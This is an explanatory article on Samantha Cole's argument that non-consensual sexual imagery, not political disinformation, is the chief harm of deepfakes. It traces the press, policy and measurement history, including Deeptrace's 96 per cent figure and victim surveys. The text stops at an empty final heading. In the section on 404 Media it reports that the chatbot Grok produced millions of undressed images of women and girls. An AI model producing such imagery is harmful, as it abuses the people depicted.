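# Samantha Cole's argument that sexual abuse, not political disinformation, is the main harm of deepfakes

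## What did Samantha Cole report in 2017, and how did the story turn to politics?

A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording in which machine learning makes a real person seem to do or say something they did not. Late in 2017, an anonymous programmer calling himself "deepfakes" was posting pornographic videos with famous women's faces in them on the discussion site Reddit. The word comes from his username, which Vice's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* (2018) explains as a play on fake photos and deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence he used. Samantha Cole, then an assistant editor at Vice's technology site Motherboard, was the first journalist to report on him. She has covered the subject ever since, lately at 404 Media, a news outlet she co-founded.

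From mid-2018, Cole argued that alarm about faked politicians drew attention away from the main use of deepfakes, which was making sexual images of women without their consent. These images are a form of non-consensual sexual imagery, which includes any sexual image of a real person, authentic or fabricated, that somebody makes or shares without that person's consent. The alarm was about political disinformation, which is false material that somebody spreads on purpose to influence voters, officials or governments. In her first months covering deepfakes, though, Cole voiced a fair amount of that alarm herself.

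### The first article

Cole (2017) broke the story on 11 December 2017 in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked*, reporting that the Reddit user had posted pornographic videos with the faces of five famous women, including the actress Gal Gadot. He would not give Cole his name, but told her he was a programmer interested in machine learning, not a professional researcher.

A face swap at that time needed hundreds of pictures of one person's face, a video to put the face on, and hours of processing on a good home computer. Film studios had produced similar effects for years with specialists and large budgets. The news was that one man had done it as a hobby. His results were rough. Cole wrote that the Gadot video would not fool anyone who looked closely, though it seemed believable at a glance.

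Much of the article is about consent. Cole showed the video to Alia Janine, a retired porn performer, who found it disturbing and thought it disrespectful to the actresses and to the performers whose bodies appeared in the films. Another performer, Grace Evangeline, told her that faking a celebrity's sex scene takes away the celebrity's consent. When Cole asked the video's creator about revenge porn and blackmail, he answered that people can use any technology with bad motives. Cole already saw a risk to people who weren't celebrities. With so many selfies online, she wrote, it was not hard to imagine an amateur making a fake sex tape of someone he wanted to harass.

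Cole's article does not mention elections, politicians or fake news, but it does raise a broader worry about evidence. Cole wrote that it would soon be trivially easy to fabricate believable video of people "doing and saying things they never did", and only then added, "Even having sex." Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, told her that within a few months nobody would be able to distinguish forgeries from real footage. He was years too early. In January 2026 the digital forensics researcher Hany Farid said on Science Friday's *Deepfakes Are Everywhere. What Can We Do?* (2026) that people in his laboratory's tests did no better than chance with still images, but still did slightly better than chance with video. The first report thus treated the sexual videos both as a story in themselves and as a sign of a broader problem with video evidence, and a reader more interested in that problem could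 easily take it up from there.

### An app, a second article and the bans

In January 2018 the number of people making the videos rose sharply. Another Reddit user released a free program for people who could not write code, and late in the month Motherboard ran Cole's second article. According to the summary in Sophos News' *AI fake porn could cast any of us*, production had "exploded", thousands of people were making the videos, and the program's author was promising a one-button version. Vice's *The toxic online culture of AI-assisted porn* recounts that Reddit users also began sharing videos of private citizens, including their high school girlfriends, without their knowledge.

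The Week's *AI-generated fake celebrity porn takes over Reddit* reported that the users' forum had more than 15,000 members around then. Within a couple of weeks it had nearly 90,000, according to Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018). Vice says fans set up the forum in the weeks after Motherboard found the man in December, but Timothy Anderson of Stanford University dates it to 2 November 2017. If Vice is right, the whole community formed after the press coverage began, though it is unclear how much of its growth the coverage caused.

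The second article came closer to questions of public truth. Deborah Johnson, an emeritus professor of applied ethics at the University of Virginia, told Cole that "the whole business of trust and reliability is undermined by this stuff". Cole also mentioned a non-sexual video in which a user had combined footage of Hitler with footage of Mauricio Macri, then president of Argentina. Other outlets explicitly linked deepfakes to disinformation. On 30 January Engadget ran its version under the headline *Fake porn is the new fake news, and the internet isn't ready* (2018). A writer at Sophos News, working from the same Motherboard article, took the opposite line and told readers to forget fake news because this was the age of fake porn.

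The companies that hosted the videos in effect sided with Sophos. Sophos News' *Deepfakes AI celebrity porn channel shut down by Discord* (2018) reported that Discord, a chat service, had closed a channel devoted to the videos by the end of January. The image host Gfycat also announced a ban. On 6 February Pornhub told Motherboard that it considered deepfakes non-consensual and would not allow them, and The Next Web's *Twitter, Pornhub and other platforms ban AI-generated celebrity porn* (2018) quoted the statement the next day. Twitter suspended an account within hours of a question from Motherboard. Reddit, where the videos first appeared, was slower. Vice's *Twitter Is the Latest Platform to Ban AI-Generated Porn* noted that the company had ignored repeated requests for comment for 12 days.

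Reddit closed the forum on 7 February under a rewritten rule against what it calls involuntary pornography. It also shut older forums whose members had used Photoshop for years to paste celebrities' faces onto porn performers, but left up offshoots that carried no pornography. Twitter relied on an existing policy against intimate media produced or distributed without the subject's consent. Neither company mentioned fake news in its statements to Motherboard. These rules applied whether or not a video deceived anyone, which baffled some Reddit users. DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* (2018) quoted one who asked, "If they're clearly fake, what's the problem?"

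### Cole on fake news

Shortly before the Reddit ban, Cole raised concerns about both politics and harm to individuals in an interview with NPR's Scott Simon, which KQED's *Deepfakes* carried, but she did not yet rank them. She said that celebrities and porn performers made easy targets because so many pictures of them were public, "but so are politicians", and that sorting out what was real would be difficult "in an era of fake news". She also said that a celebrity could at least sue over the misuse of her image, whereas the average person had little recourse because revenge porn laws lacked the wording to cover a fabricated video.

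A much darker forecast followed on 12 February, when BuzzFeed News profiled Aviv Ovadya, a technologist at the University of Michigan who had warned of a misinformation crisis shortly before the 2016 US election. *He Predicted the 2016 Fake News Crisis* (Warzel, 2018) describes what Ovadya expected next, an information apocalypse or "infocalypse". In one scenario, somebody fabricates a recording of Donald Trump or Kim Jong Un declaring nuclear war. Ovadya said the recording would only have to be good enough to provoke a reckless response. In another, people who can no longer tell true from false stop following the news altogether. Renee DiResta, who studied computational propaganda, told Warzel that nobody even had to make a fake, because a person caught on tape could point to the technology and deny that the tape was real. Legal scholars soon named this advantage the liar's dividend.

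None of this had happened yet, and Ovadya presented it as a prediction. A large amount of face-swapped pornography already existed, but Warzel gave it one sentence in a long article.

Four days later Cole and Ovadya were both guests on the public radio programme Science Friday, for *The Reality-Distorting Tools Of The Future* (2018). The special counsel Robert Mueller indicted 13 Russians that day for meddling in the 2016 election, and the host, Ira Flatow, mentioned the indictments on air. Flatow opened with Cole and the Reddit videos, then introduced the other guests to move on to "the bigger picture", by which he meant reality and fake news.

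Cole went along with the turn to politics. When asked what such videos might do to diplomacy, she said things were already bad with fake news. She said people had been splicing videos in 2016 to show events that never happened, and "this is just the next level in that". She said video had long been "our gold standard of truth", and what scared her most was that a fake "doesn't have to be that believable to actually be seen as true".

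That last remark doesn't fit well with the rest. If viewers will accept a crude fake, then machine learning adds less to political deception than the phrase "next level" implies, and Cole eventually said so. She was also careful on air not to overstate how easy the technique was. When Flatow said that his staff had tried to put his face into *Casablanca* and that the result "was not pretty", she agreed that it took patience, some knowledge and decent hardware.

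Cole still acknowledged these early worries in May 2019. In Vice's *Americans Don't Need Deepfakes to Believe Lies About Nancy Pelosi*, she recalled that Motherboard's discovery had made everyone ask how society, in a world of fake news, could cope with believable videos of people saying things they never said, but by then she thought the answer had gone badly wrong.

### Washington takes it up

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was already funding work on detection. Siwei Lyu, a forensics researcher at the University at Albany, told Flatow's listeners about its four-year programme, which brought universities, companies and government together to find ways of spotting manipulated media. Lyu hoped it would lead to a service where anybody could upload a video and find out whether it was authentic. Ovadya doubted that this could work for long, since a forger with access to the detector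 could use it to train a better forgery. Detection would also have done little for the women in the Reddit videos, which were posted in a forum that advertised them as fakes.

The political version of the story gained a prominent example in April 2018, when BuzzFeed published a video in which the director Jordan Peele made Barack Obama appear to say things he had not said. Resnick (2018) noted in the Vox article *Deepfakes and Fake Media are Coming for our Memories* that BuzzFeed had made the video with the same program that the pornographers used. Rolling Stone's *Face-Swapping Porn* was subtitled "How a Creepy Internet Trend Could Threaten Democracy".

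Senator Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, raised deepfakes on 15 May at a hearing for William Evanina, the nominee to run the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. Evanina had not heard the word, according to Broadcasting & Cable's *Rubio*. In July Rubio gave a speech about deepfakes at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He said that an enemy of the United States once needed ten aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, but that increasingly "a very realistic fake video" would do, del Guidice (2018) reported in The Daily Signal's *'Deep Fake' Technology Is a Threat to National Security*. He described a newsroom that runs such a video of a senator and adds the senator's denial at the end. Most viewers would believe the video, he said in remarks that WDBO quoted. At the Atlantic Council, another think tank,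 he argued that a fake might need to look credible only briefly to affect an election, according to FCW's *Rubio warns on 'deep fakes' in disinformation campaigns* (2018).

The meaning of "deepfake" was broadening. The Heritage Foundation's *Deep Fakes* (2018), the announcement for Rubio's event, lists exploitation, intimidation and personal sabotage among the dangers to individuals and calls the risks to democracy and national security profound, but does not mention sex. The event shared its full title with a law article by Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, *Deep Fakes*, which describes pornographers as "early adopters" and applies the label to every sort of realistic digital forgery. Press reports sometimes gave the original use only a clause. CBS News' *I never said that! High-tech deception of 'deepfake' videos*, from the same summer, says people have so far used deepfakes mostly "to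 smear celebrities or as gags", then turns to Rubio and hostile states without mentioning the high school girlfriends.

In July 2018, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and the Intelligence Committee's vice chairman, warned in a draft white paper of "an unprecedented wave of false and defamatory content", as quoted in Techdirt's *Senator Mark Warner Lays Out Ideas For Regulating Internet Platforms* (2018). He suggested narrowing Section 230, the law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post, so that people could sue platforms that failed to take a deepfake down. They would have sued over wrongs done to a particular person, such as defamation. The proposal could therefore in principle have helped a woman in a fabricated sexual video, even though Warner was writing about social media and disinformation at large.

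Senator Ben Sasse, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the first federal bill on deepfakes, the *Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act of 2018*, on 21 December 2018. It would have made it a crime to create or knowingly distribute a deepfake with the intent of facilitating another crime or a civil wrong. The maximum sentence was ordinarily two years in prison, but rose to ten if the deepfake could be expected to facilitate violence or affect a government proceeding, including an election or the conduct of foreign relations. The bill does not mention sexual images or consent. Someone who made a sexual deepfake to harass a woman might have come under the two-year provision, if a prosecutor could prove the intent.

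Sasse's bill expired days later, at the end of the year. Axios' *Lawmakers plunge into "deepfake" war* (2019) reported that he planned to reintroduce it, and that Warner and Adam Schiff, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, were considering bills of their own. Sasse told Axios that deepfakes "can be tailor-made to drive Americans apart" and complained, half a year after Rubio's speeches, that Washington was not really discussing the problem. The same report described a New York state bill that took a different approach and would have punished people who knowingly made digital videos, photographs or audio of others without their consent.

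In October 2019 Warner and Rubio wrote jointly to 11 social media companies, and this time they ranked the harms. The senators wrote that deepfakes, however concerning for the people they falsely portray, were "an especially grave threat to the public's trust" in what it sees and hears. Senator Mark Warner's office made the letters public in *Warner, Rubio Express Concern over Growing Threat Posed by Deepfakes* (2019). Of the seven questions they asked the companies, one was about how to handle a complaint from a deepfake's victim, and none was about sexual images.

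## What does Cole argue, and how has the argument changed?

Cole objected to this ranking of harms long before the senators put it in writing. Her argument changed over four articles between June 2018 and June 2019, and she called the abuse of women the worst use of deepfakes only in the last one.

### Four articles in a year

*Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*, published by Vice on 18 June 2018, is about where deepfake videos came from and how quickly journalists lost interest in their origins. Cole wrote that in major news outlets the story had "blitzed straight past sex and consent" into fake news, with reporters imagining a fabricated Donald Trump launching nuclear weapons. She had spent weeks in forums where men discussed women's faces as datasets and helped one another with failed attempts. One of the women, a minor YouTube celebrity, nearly cried when Cole asked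 how she had found out about the videos of her. Her middle-school-aged viewers had found them and wanted to know if it was really her.

Cole attributed deepfakes to men's sense of entitlement. Men had long traded pictures of women without permission in online spaces where nobody challenged them, and she thought the same culture had produced pickup artists and incels (men who resent women for not sleeping with them). She was happy for people to discuss fake news or the ethics of AI, provided they first acknowledged that men had made this technology to do as they liked with women's bodies. In the same sentence, she recognized the political danger, calling deepfakes "the technology that could start a nuclear war".

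Two months later, Cole turned to what governments were doing about deepfakes in *There Is No Tech Solution to Deepfakes*, which Motherboard (2018) ran on 14 August. The article opens with the daily email of deepfake stories that Google sent her, which mixed warnings about war with news of Hollywood face swaps. She wrote that "maybe" somebody would fake a declaration of war by Trump and get everyone killed, but she complained that this fear "skips right past" problems people already had, such as consent and the ownership of one's own image.

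She also gave two reasons to doubt that DARPA's detectors would help much. One was the arms race that Ovadya had described on the radio in February. Lyu's team at Albany had found that people in deepfakes blinked unnaturally, but he conceded that a good forgery could pass the test, and he kept the team's better method secret to preserve a small lead. The other was that Gfycat had promised to find the videos automatically, yet months later Motherboard still found plenty of them on the site.

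Cole's other reason was that someone who wants to see Obama say racist things will see it "regardless of whether he blinks". If that is right, even a perfect detector would change few minds. Her evidence was thin. She cited a spoof interview with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, then a candidate for Congress, that the conservative outlet CRTV had cut together with ordinary editing. More than a million people watched it and some believed it, but Cole had no figure for how many did. She still wanted work on detection to continue, alongside better moderation and teaching people when to be sceptical.

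She got a more prominent example on 23 May 2019, when President Trump tweeted a video of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, stumbling over her words. Hours earlier, Cole had reported on a method developed at Samsung for animating a face from a single picture. She pointed out in Vice that nobody had needed such technology to make Pelosi look bad. Somebody had slowed the footage to 75 per cent of its speed and adjusted the pitch of Pelosi's voice so that she seemed drunk. Misleading video made by ordinary editing, without machine learning, is now called a cheapfake or shallowfake.

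Cole had mixed up two videos. The slowed one showed Pelosi at an event of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, and had 2.8 million views by the following Monday, according to PolitiFact (2019). Trump's video was a 30-second montage of verbal stumbles from a Fox Business programme. Euronews (2019) reported that Hany Farid did not believe anyone had slowed the montage, though he called it "highly deceptive". The mistake does not weaken her argument, because both videos were crude edits.

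In the same article she wrote that she had seen no evidence since December 2017 of anyone using deepfakes to sway politics, and that as a destructive political force they were "just hype". But she argued that they had already harmed women, and gave the example of a journalist in India whose face harassers put into a pornographic video after she took a stand against the rape of a young girl.

The harassers in that case used a sexual deepfake against a journalist who had taken a public position, which is a political use by most definitions, so the case doesn't fit neatly into either of Cole's categories. Cole's statement that she had seen no evidence of deepfakes swaying politics holds only if "swaying politics" means changing the minds of voters or officials.

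Cole (2019) made her ranking of sexual abuse above political disinformation explicit on 26 June 2019, in *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman*. The article reported on DeepNude, an early nudify app (software that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fabricated nude). The app took about 30 seconds, required no skill and worked only on women. Its anonymous creator, who called himself Alberto, withdrew it the next day, and Motherboard removed sample images of celebrities from the article after readers, academics and colleagues objected.

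Cole wrote that the "most devastating use of deepfakes" had always been against women, but that the press and politicians had concentrated on disinformation and women were "left behind for a more political, US-centric political narrative". Katelyn Bowden, who ran a group campaigning against revenge porn, told her that a woman could now become a victim without ever taking a nude photo. The lawyer Carrie Goldberg told her that the gap in state revenge porn laws was still mostly open.

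### Five claims

Cole makes five separate claims in these articles, any one of which could be true while another is false. She says that deepfakes began as sexual images of women, that this is still their most common use, that it is the gravest harm they have actually done, that the press and lawmakers have neglected it, and that political liars do not need deepfakes.

Cole's account of how deepfakes began is the best-supported part of her argument, because she interviewed the man whose username became the word. Her claim that entitlement motivates the makers is harder to establish. The man she interviewed mentioned only an interest in machine learning. Alberto, who made DeepNude, spoke of fun, curiosity and money trouble, and said the program worked only on women because nude pictures of women were easier to find. He had asked himself whether it could hurt someone, and decided that somebody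 else would release such a program within a year if he did not. Cole could fairly answer that releasing it despite that doubt showed the entitlement she describes. A proper test would need evidence about many makers, such as what they write to one another and whom they choose to depict.

However, a technology's origin is weak evidence of its gravest effects. The US military paid for the network that the internet grew out of, but that is no reason to think the worst things on the internet today are military. Cole wrote that the consequences of forgetting how deepfakes began would be "more dire than we can predict", but she did not say what they would be.

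Researchers can check the claim about the most common use by counting. Cole cited no count in any of the four articles. Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection, published one in October 2019 and classed 96 per cent of the videos it found as pornographic. Vice reported that result alongside a passage from Cole's June 2018 essay. Researchers doing such a count must choose where to look and whether to count videos, viewings or people depicted. They are unlikely to find pictures that stay on a schoolboy's phone.

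Even a perfect count would not settle which harm is gravest, because a forged recording that set off a riot would count once and a hobbyist's 50 clips of the same actress would count 50 times. DW's *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise* gave the 96 per cent figure and also said, without contradiction, that deepfakes were "creating real-world political crises". Comparing the harms requires knowing how badly each kind of fake hurts people, how many it hurts and whether the damage can be undone. The relevant evidence would be victims' testimony and signs of lost work or of women leaving public life for sexual images, and changed votes or violence that would not otherwise have happened for political fakes. Fraud belongs in the comparison too. Croft (2019) reported in Fortune that October on evidence that scammers had begun to use the tools on businesses, a harm that Cole's four articles do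 not discuss.

It is also hard to weigh harm that has happened against harm that might. Cole did not try to estimate the risk of nuclear war, which she called "the most extreme end result". She objected that it was getting more attention than what men were already doing to women. A person who worried about Ovadya's scenarios could accept everything she wrote about women and still reply that a one-in-a-million chance each year of a war killing ten million people averages ten deaths a year, but nobody had any basis for that probability.

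Headlines, hearings, bills and research funding would show whether the press and lawmakers neglected sexual abuse through deepfakes, but Cole relied on emails she had received and a list of worried politicians. The federal record of 2018 supports her claim reasonably well, though newspapers were less one-sided than she suggested. In January 2019, for example, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) ran an article on men using fake pornography to harass and humiliate women. One of those women, the feminist critic Anita Sarkeesian, said it could hurt the job prospects of women without a public profile.

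Some states also acted faster than the federal government. By October 2019, Virginia had extended its ban on non-consensual pornography to deepfakes, and California had passed two laws at once, Tech Brew (2019) reported. One California law let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves, and the other banned deepfakes of political candidates within 60 days of an election. California thus treated the two harms roughly equally, only a few months after Cole wrote that women had been left behind.

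The Pelosi videos support the last claim, that deepfakes are unnecessary for political lying. They show that a crude edit can reach millions of people. They do not show that machine learning adds nothing, because an editor can only slow down or rearrange existing footage, whereas a deepfake can make a candidate appear to confess to a crime. Experiments could compare how many people believe each kind of fake, and a record of real elections would show whether deepfakes had done anything that a crude edit could not. Much may depend on the target. David Doermann of the University at Buffalo told NPR (2020) that deepfakes could do substantial damage in local races, while other experts expected people to debunk fakes of national candidates quickly. If deepfakes turned out to be useless in politics, the abuse of women would make up a larger share of the harm they do, but it would be no worse than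 before.

### What Cole does not dispute

Cole took disinformation seriously in these years. In the August 2018 article for Motherboard, she wrote that "what we should actually fear most" was a culture in which masses of people believe something unreal because a video seems to show it. She did not name sexual abuse as the greatest fear, and she said that Rubio "got it right" in his story about the faked senator. In May 2019 she again named gullibility as the real threat from manipulated video.

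In two of the four articles, Cole's greatest stated fear is mass deception, much as it was on the radio in February 2018. But she came to reject the idea that deepfakes were an important cause of it. She claims that the abuse of women is the main harm of deepfakes, and has not extended that claim to manipulated video in general, which she thought could deceive people with only simple editing.

### At 404 Media

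In 404 Media's *Laws About Deepfakes Can't Leave Sex Workers Behind*, Cole wrote in 2024 that people had "finally started to realize" that sexual deepfakes made without consent, rather than disinformation, "have always been the primary use of the technology". The article probably dates from about June of that year, since 404 Media's *Samantha Cole* page lists it just before her report on Senator Ted Cruz's TAKE IT DOWN bill.

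Cole's new objection was that coverage of deepfake victims centred on the woman whose face appeared, particularly if she was as famous as Taylor Swift. She wrote that "there are at least two people in every deepfake". The second is the person whose body is shown, nearly always a porn performer, who chooses carefully whom to share that body with and whose face the software has erased. Cole had written about the performers' side since her first article, but now that Congress was drafting laws, she made it her main subject.

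Counting two victims in each deepfake fits face swaps better than newer tools. Farid explained on Science Friday in January 2026 that a nudify app keeps the victim's head and the background and generates everything below the neck. The resulting image need not contain a second recognisable person. Performers are still harmed, however. MIT Technology Review reported that their bodies now mostly serve as training data, often in no identifiable form, and that people can copy a performer's entire likeness and make the copy do things the performer never agreed to. Tech Policy Press adds that fabricated nudes of sex workers give people for free what the workers sell.

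By 2025, Cole's charge of neglect was hard to sustain against state legislatures. Cole (2025), in *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now*, reported that Michigan had joined 47 other states in passing deepfake laws. Michigan's law made it illegal to create AI-generated sexual imagery of a person without their written consent.

From late December 2025, people used Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into his social network X, to undress women and girls in photographs, making millions of such images. In 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026), Cole called this "an escalation of the way it's always been" and said that almost nothing about how society views the material had changed in seven years. This is compatible with "finally started to realize" if people had learned what deepfakes were for and carried on regardless, though it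 sounds like a retreat. She wrote that everyone had agreed in 2017 that making such images was "gross and weird", and that since then the occasional offender had gone to jail while the industry grew.

She also wrote that the behaviour behind sharing a fabricated image is not very different from that behind sharing a stolen one. The reasoning in her Pelosi article, that deepfakes matter little in politics because crude edits already worked, could also apply to sexual abuse, since Photoshop fakes came years earlier. The difference is that deepfakes made anybody a possible victim, because making one now took only a phone and one picture, as Cole said on Science Friday.

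In the same interview she said that victims lose job opportunities, make their accounts private and stop joining conversations, often without knowing whether the person responsible is a neighbour or a colleague. She called this a "chilling effect on women's speech". An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) that month made a similar point, that the threat alone discourages women from taking part online and so harms women as a group. This is the strongest support for Cole's argument about the seriousness of the harm, because it adds a public harm to the private ones. It also makes sexual abuse harder to separate from politics, as the Indian journalist's case had already suggested.

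Cole wanted app stores to suspend Grok, which she said plainly broke Apple's terms, and thought that teaching children about consent might help in 10 to 15 years. She also wanted to reduce the stigma on sex work, because she believed that sexual deepfakes work as a weapon only when society despises women who control their sexuality. These remedies had little to do with detecting fakes. TechStuff's *What Happens When AI Undresses You?*, another interview with her about Grok, covered how X and the authorities responded.

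Cole told Science Friday that she would be watching to see whether the platforms faced any repercussions at all. If they didn't, she said, "it's a free-for-all". *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November 2026. The states allege that SpaceX misled consumers about the safety of its AI products and failed to stop the images from spreading on X.

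## What do Deeptrace's 96 per cent figure and later counts show?

Deeptrace published its count on 7 October 2019, according to DW, a little over three months after Cole's DeepNude article. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) found 14,678 deepfake videos online, nearly twice the 7,964 the company had found in December 2018. Politicians still quote its finding that 96 per cent of the videos were pornographic, but that share depends heavily on where Deeptrace looked.

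### How Deeptrace counted

Deeptrace gathered its data in June and July 2019. It searched the ten most visited mainstream pornography sites for videos labelled as deepfakes and counted 802 results. It then used Google and links from deepfake forums to find sites devoted to deepfake pornography, which held another 13,254 videos, for a total of 14,056.

The team looked for non-pornographic deepfakes on YouTube, Vimeo, LiveLeak and Dailymotion. A YouTube search for deepfakes returned too many videos that only discussed them, so the team counted only videos from channels that published mostly deepfakes. It excluded Reddit on the grounds that almost all the deepfakes posted there were YouTube videos. Of the 14,678 videos in the total, 14,056 were pornographic and 622 were not. The pornographic share was therefore 95.8 per cent, which Deeptrace rounded up to 96.

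To find out who appeared in the videos, the researchers extracted names from the video titles and page code of five of the largest dedicated sites. They then looked up the names in Wikidata, an open database that lists the gender, nationality and profession of well-known people. All the subjects were women, 99 per cent worked in entertainment, and a quarter were K-pop singers. On 14 YouTube channels, by contrast, 61 per cent of the subjects were men and 12 per cent were politicians. Giorgio Patrini, Deeptrace's chief executive, told VICE that the pornographic sample contained 7,144 videos and the YouTube sample fewer than 500.

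This method was bound to miss private citizens. A man's former girlfriend, for example, would have no Wikidata entry, so the breakdown would have left her out even if her name was in the title. The 99 per cent therefore describes only the famous women in the videos and is not evidence that ordinary women were safe.

### How far to trust the 96 per cent

The percentage is sensitive to the small number of non-pornographic videos. If Deeptrace had found about 940 more of them, the pornographic share would have fallen to 90 per cent. The 14 YouTube channels in the sample averaged fewer than 36 videos each, so about 27 more channels of that size would have been enough. Reducing the share to half would have taken 13,434 more non-pornographic videos, or over 370 such channels. A few missed channels could therefore change the exact figure, but Deeptrace is unlikely to have overlooked enough of them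 to overturn the majority.

A more serious problem is that Deeptrace could find only videos that somebody had labelled as deepfakes or posted in a place known for them. A forger who wants to fool voters would avoid both. He is also likely to use Facebook or Twitter, where the Pelosi videos spread, and neither is on Deeptrace's list of video sources. The count could therefore hardly have detected successful political disinformation. It would also have missed sexual deepfakes that men sent one another privately, and nobody knows whether there were more of these or more undetected political deepfakes.

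In IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, lead author Henry Ajder acknowledged other gaps in the audit. His team had largely skipped the dark web and had not searched far beyond English-language sites, although there were signs of many viewers in South Korea.

Some of the videos Deeptrace counted may not have been deepfakes, because two of the dedicated sites carried material that people could have made without AI. This makes little difference to the 96 per cent figure. The gender analysis covered five other sites, so these two held at most 6,110 videos (13,254 minus 7,144). Even if all of those were made without AI, pornography would still make up about 93 per cent of the remaining videos.

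Deeptrace also described all the pornography as non-consensual, but reported no check of consent in its appendix. The researchers sorted videos by the kind of site they were on. The assumption that subjects did not consent is safe for film stars and pop singers, but less certain for people the team could not identify.

Deeptrace sold deepfake detection, so it benefited when people worried about deepfakes. That is a reason for caution about its claim that the number of deepfakes had doubled. It is less of a reason to doubt the 96 per cent figure, because the company had no obvious motive to exaggerate the share of pornography. Patrini's foreword warned that the integrity of democracies was at risk, and the company had advised on suspected political deepfakes in Gabon and Malaysia. Siwei Lyu and Siddharth Garg, a researcher at New York University, nevertheless told IEEE Spectrum that a university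 should lead the next count and submit it to peer review.

A share of videos is also a poor guide to how many people watch them. Deeptrace recorded 134 million views on four of the pornographic sites, an average of at least 18,800 per video. The Pelosi clip that Trump tweeted had more than 6.3 million views by the end of July 2019, up to 335 times that average, but the survey excluded it because it was not a deepfake. Deeptrace published no total for views of the 622 non-pornographic videos, so its data cannot show whether pornographic or non-pornographic deepfakes reached more people.

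View counts are a poor measure of harm because a stranger's view counts the same as one by an employer, who could fire the woman depicted.

### Cole and the figure

Cole made her main statements before Deeptrace published its count, so she could not have based them on it. Deeptrace cited her DeepNude article in its case study of the app. The count supports her claim about the most common use of deepfakes, at least for videos that people shared openly in 2019.

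Motherboard treated the result as confirmation of its earlier reporting. The VICE article that quotes Cole's June 2018 essay says the finding came "to the surprise of absolutely no one". It lists Joseph Cox, another Motherboard journalist, as the contact for readers with information, so he probably wrote it. No article has turned up in which Cole herself uses the 96 per cent figure, though she may cite it in her 2022 book or her work for 404 Media.

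### The 98 per cent figure

Many people now quote 98 per cent instead, a figure from Home Security Heroes' *2023 State of Deepfakes* (2023), which was based on 95,820 videos, 85 channels and more than 100 websites. Euronews (2023) described Home Security Heroes as a website that aims to protect people from online identity fraud, and reported that women made up 99 per cent of the people in the pornographic videos. Three members of the Northern Ireland Assembly cited the 2023 figures or Deeptrace's in a debate in January 2026. FactCheckNI found support for their statements and noted that the two reports used similar methods.

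The later report therefore probably has the same gaps in coverage. Two per cent of its 95,820 videos is about 1,900, which seems far too few to include all the satire, advertising, political fakery and celebrity face swaps online in 2023.

It also appears to have missed a great deal of pornography. WIRED's *Deepfake Porn Is Out of Control* (2023) drew on a separate study of some of the most popular sites hosting such videos. That study found 244,625 uploads over seven years, 113,000 of them in the first nine months of 2023, according to Sjouwerman's *Exponential Deepfake Porn is Out of Control And a Huge Security Risk* (2023). The Markup's *With AI, Anyone Can Be a Victim of Nonconsensual Porn* cites the Associated Press's figure of more than 143,000 new videos in 2023. With undercounts this large, the rise from 96 to 98 per cent means very little. The 550 per cent growth that politicians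 quote is no more reliable, because it compares one company's total with another's.

In *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, Han, Li, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found that MrDeepFakes, a large site that has since closed, hosted 43,000 videos in November 2023. The videos had been viewed more than 1.5 billion times. The researchers identified 3,803 people in them. According to the summary in Indicator's *Synthetic non consensual intimate imagery*, the ten most targeted celebrities each appeared in 400 to 900 videos, while over 40 per cent of the people identified appeared in only one.

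The site's policy was that targets should be famous, but 271 of the 1,942 people whom the researchers examined more closely were not celebrities. Thirty-eight newscasters in Guatemala, with little or no following on social media, appeared in more than 300 videos. Such women would mostly not have shown up in Deeptrace's breakdown.

### Surveys of victims

Surveys can reach people whose images never appear on a public site. For *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), Umbach, Henry, Beard and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries. About 2.2 per cent said they had been victims of such imagery, and 1.8 per cent admitted to victimising someone else with it. Men reported both more often than women did.

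A later survey by Umbach, Henry and colleagues covered 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 3.2 per cent said they had made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake of another adult without permission. Current and former sexual partners were the most common targets. Among those who had shared such images, 56 per cent said they had shared images of men and 41 per cent said they had shared images of women.

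This is hard to reconcile with Deeptrace's statement that deepfake pornography "exclusively targets and harms women". The difference may arise partly because pornography sites carry what their visitors want to watch, while surveys also count pictures that friends and former partners pass around. The men may also have had milder incidents in mind, since men in the ten-country survey rated the behaviour as less harmful than women did. When only one respondent in 45 reports being a victim, a few careless or joking answers can also distort the result. Still, "exclusively" describes the public sites Deeptrace analysed much better than it describes sexual deepfakes in general.

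Rates among teenagers seem to be higher. Thorn (2025), an American child-safety organisation, surveyed young people online about deepfake nudes. Thred reports that the survey had 1,200 respondents aged 13 to 20, just over 700 of them under 18. About 6 per cent of the under-18s said they had been targets, and Indicator projects this to roughly a million American teenagers. The projection is based on the answers of just over 40 teenagers, so even with a perfectly random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 8 per cent.

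The largest estimate comes from research by UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol in 11 countries. UNICEF's *'Deepfake abuse is abuse'* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. In some of the countries, this happened to one child in 25.

In a survey by Internet Matters, an industry-funded British non-profit, 55 per cent of teenagers thought a deepfake nude would be worse than a real one, according to Indicator. A 16-year-old girl explained that she would at least have chosen to take a real picture. That is evidence for Cole's emphasis on consent, but it compares the severity of two kinds of sexual abuse and doesn't cover political deepfakes.

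### Grok

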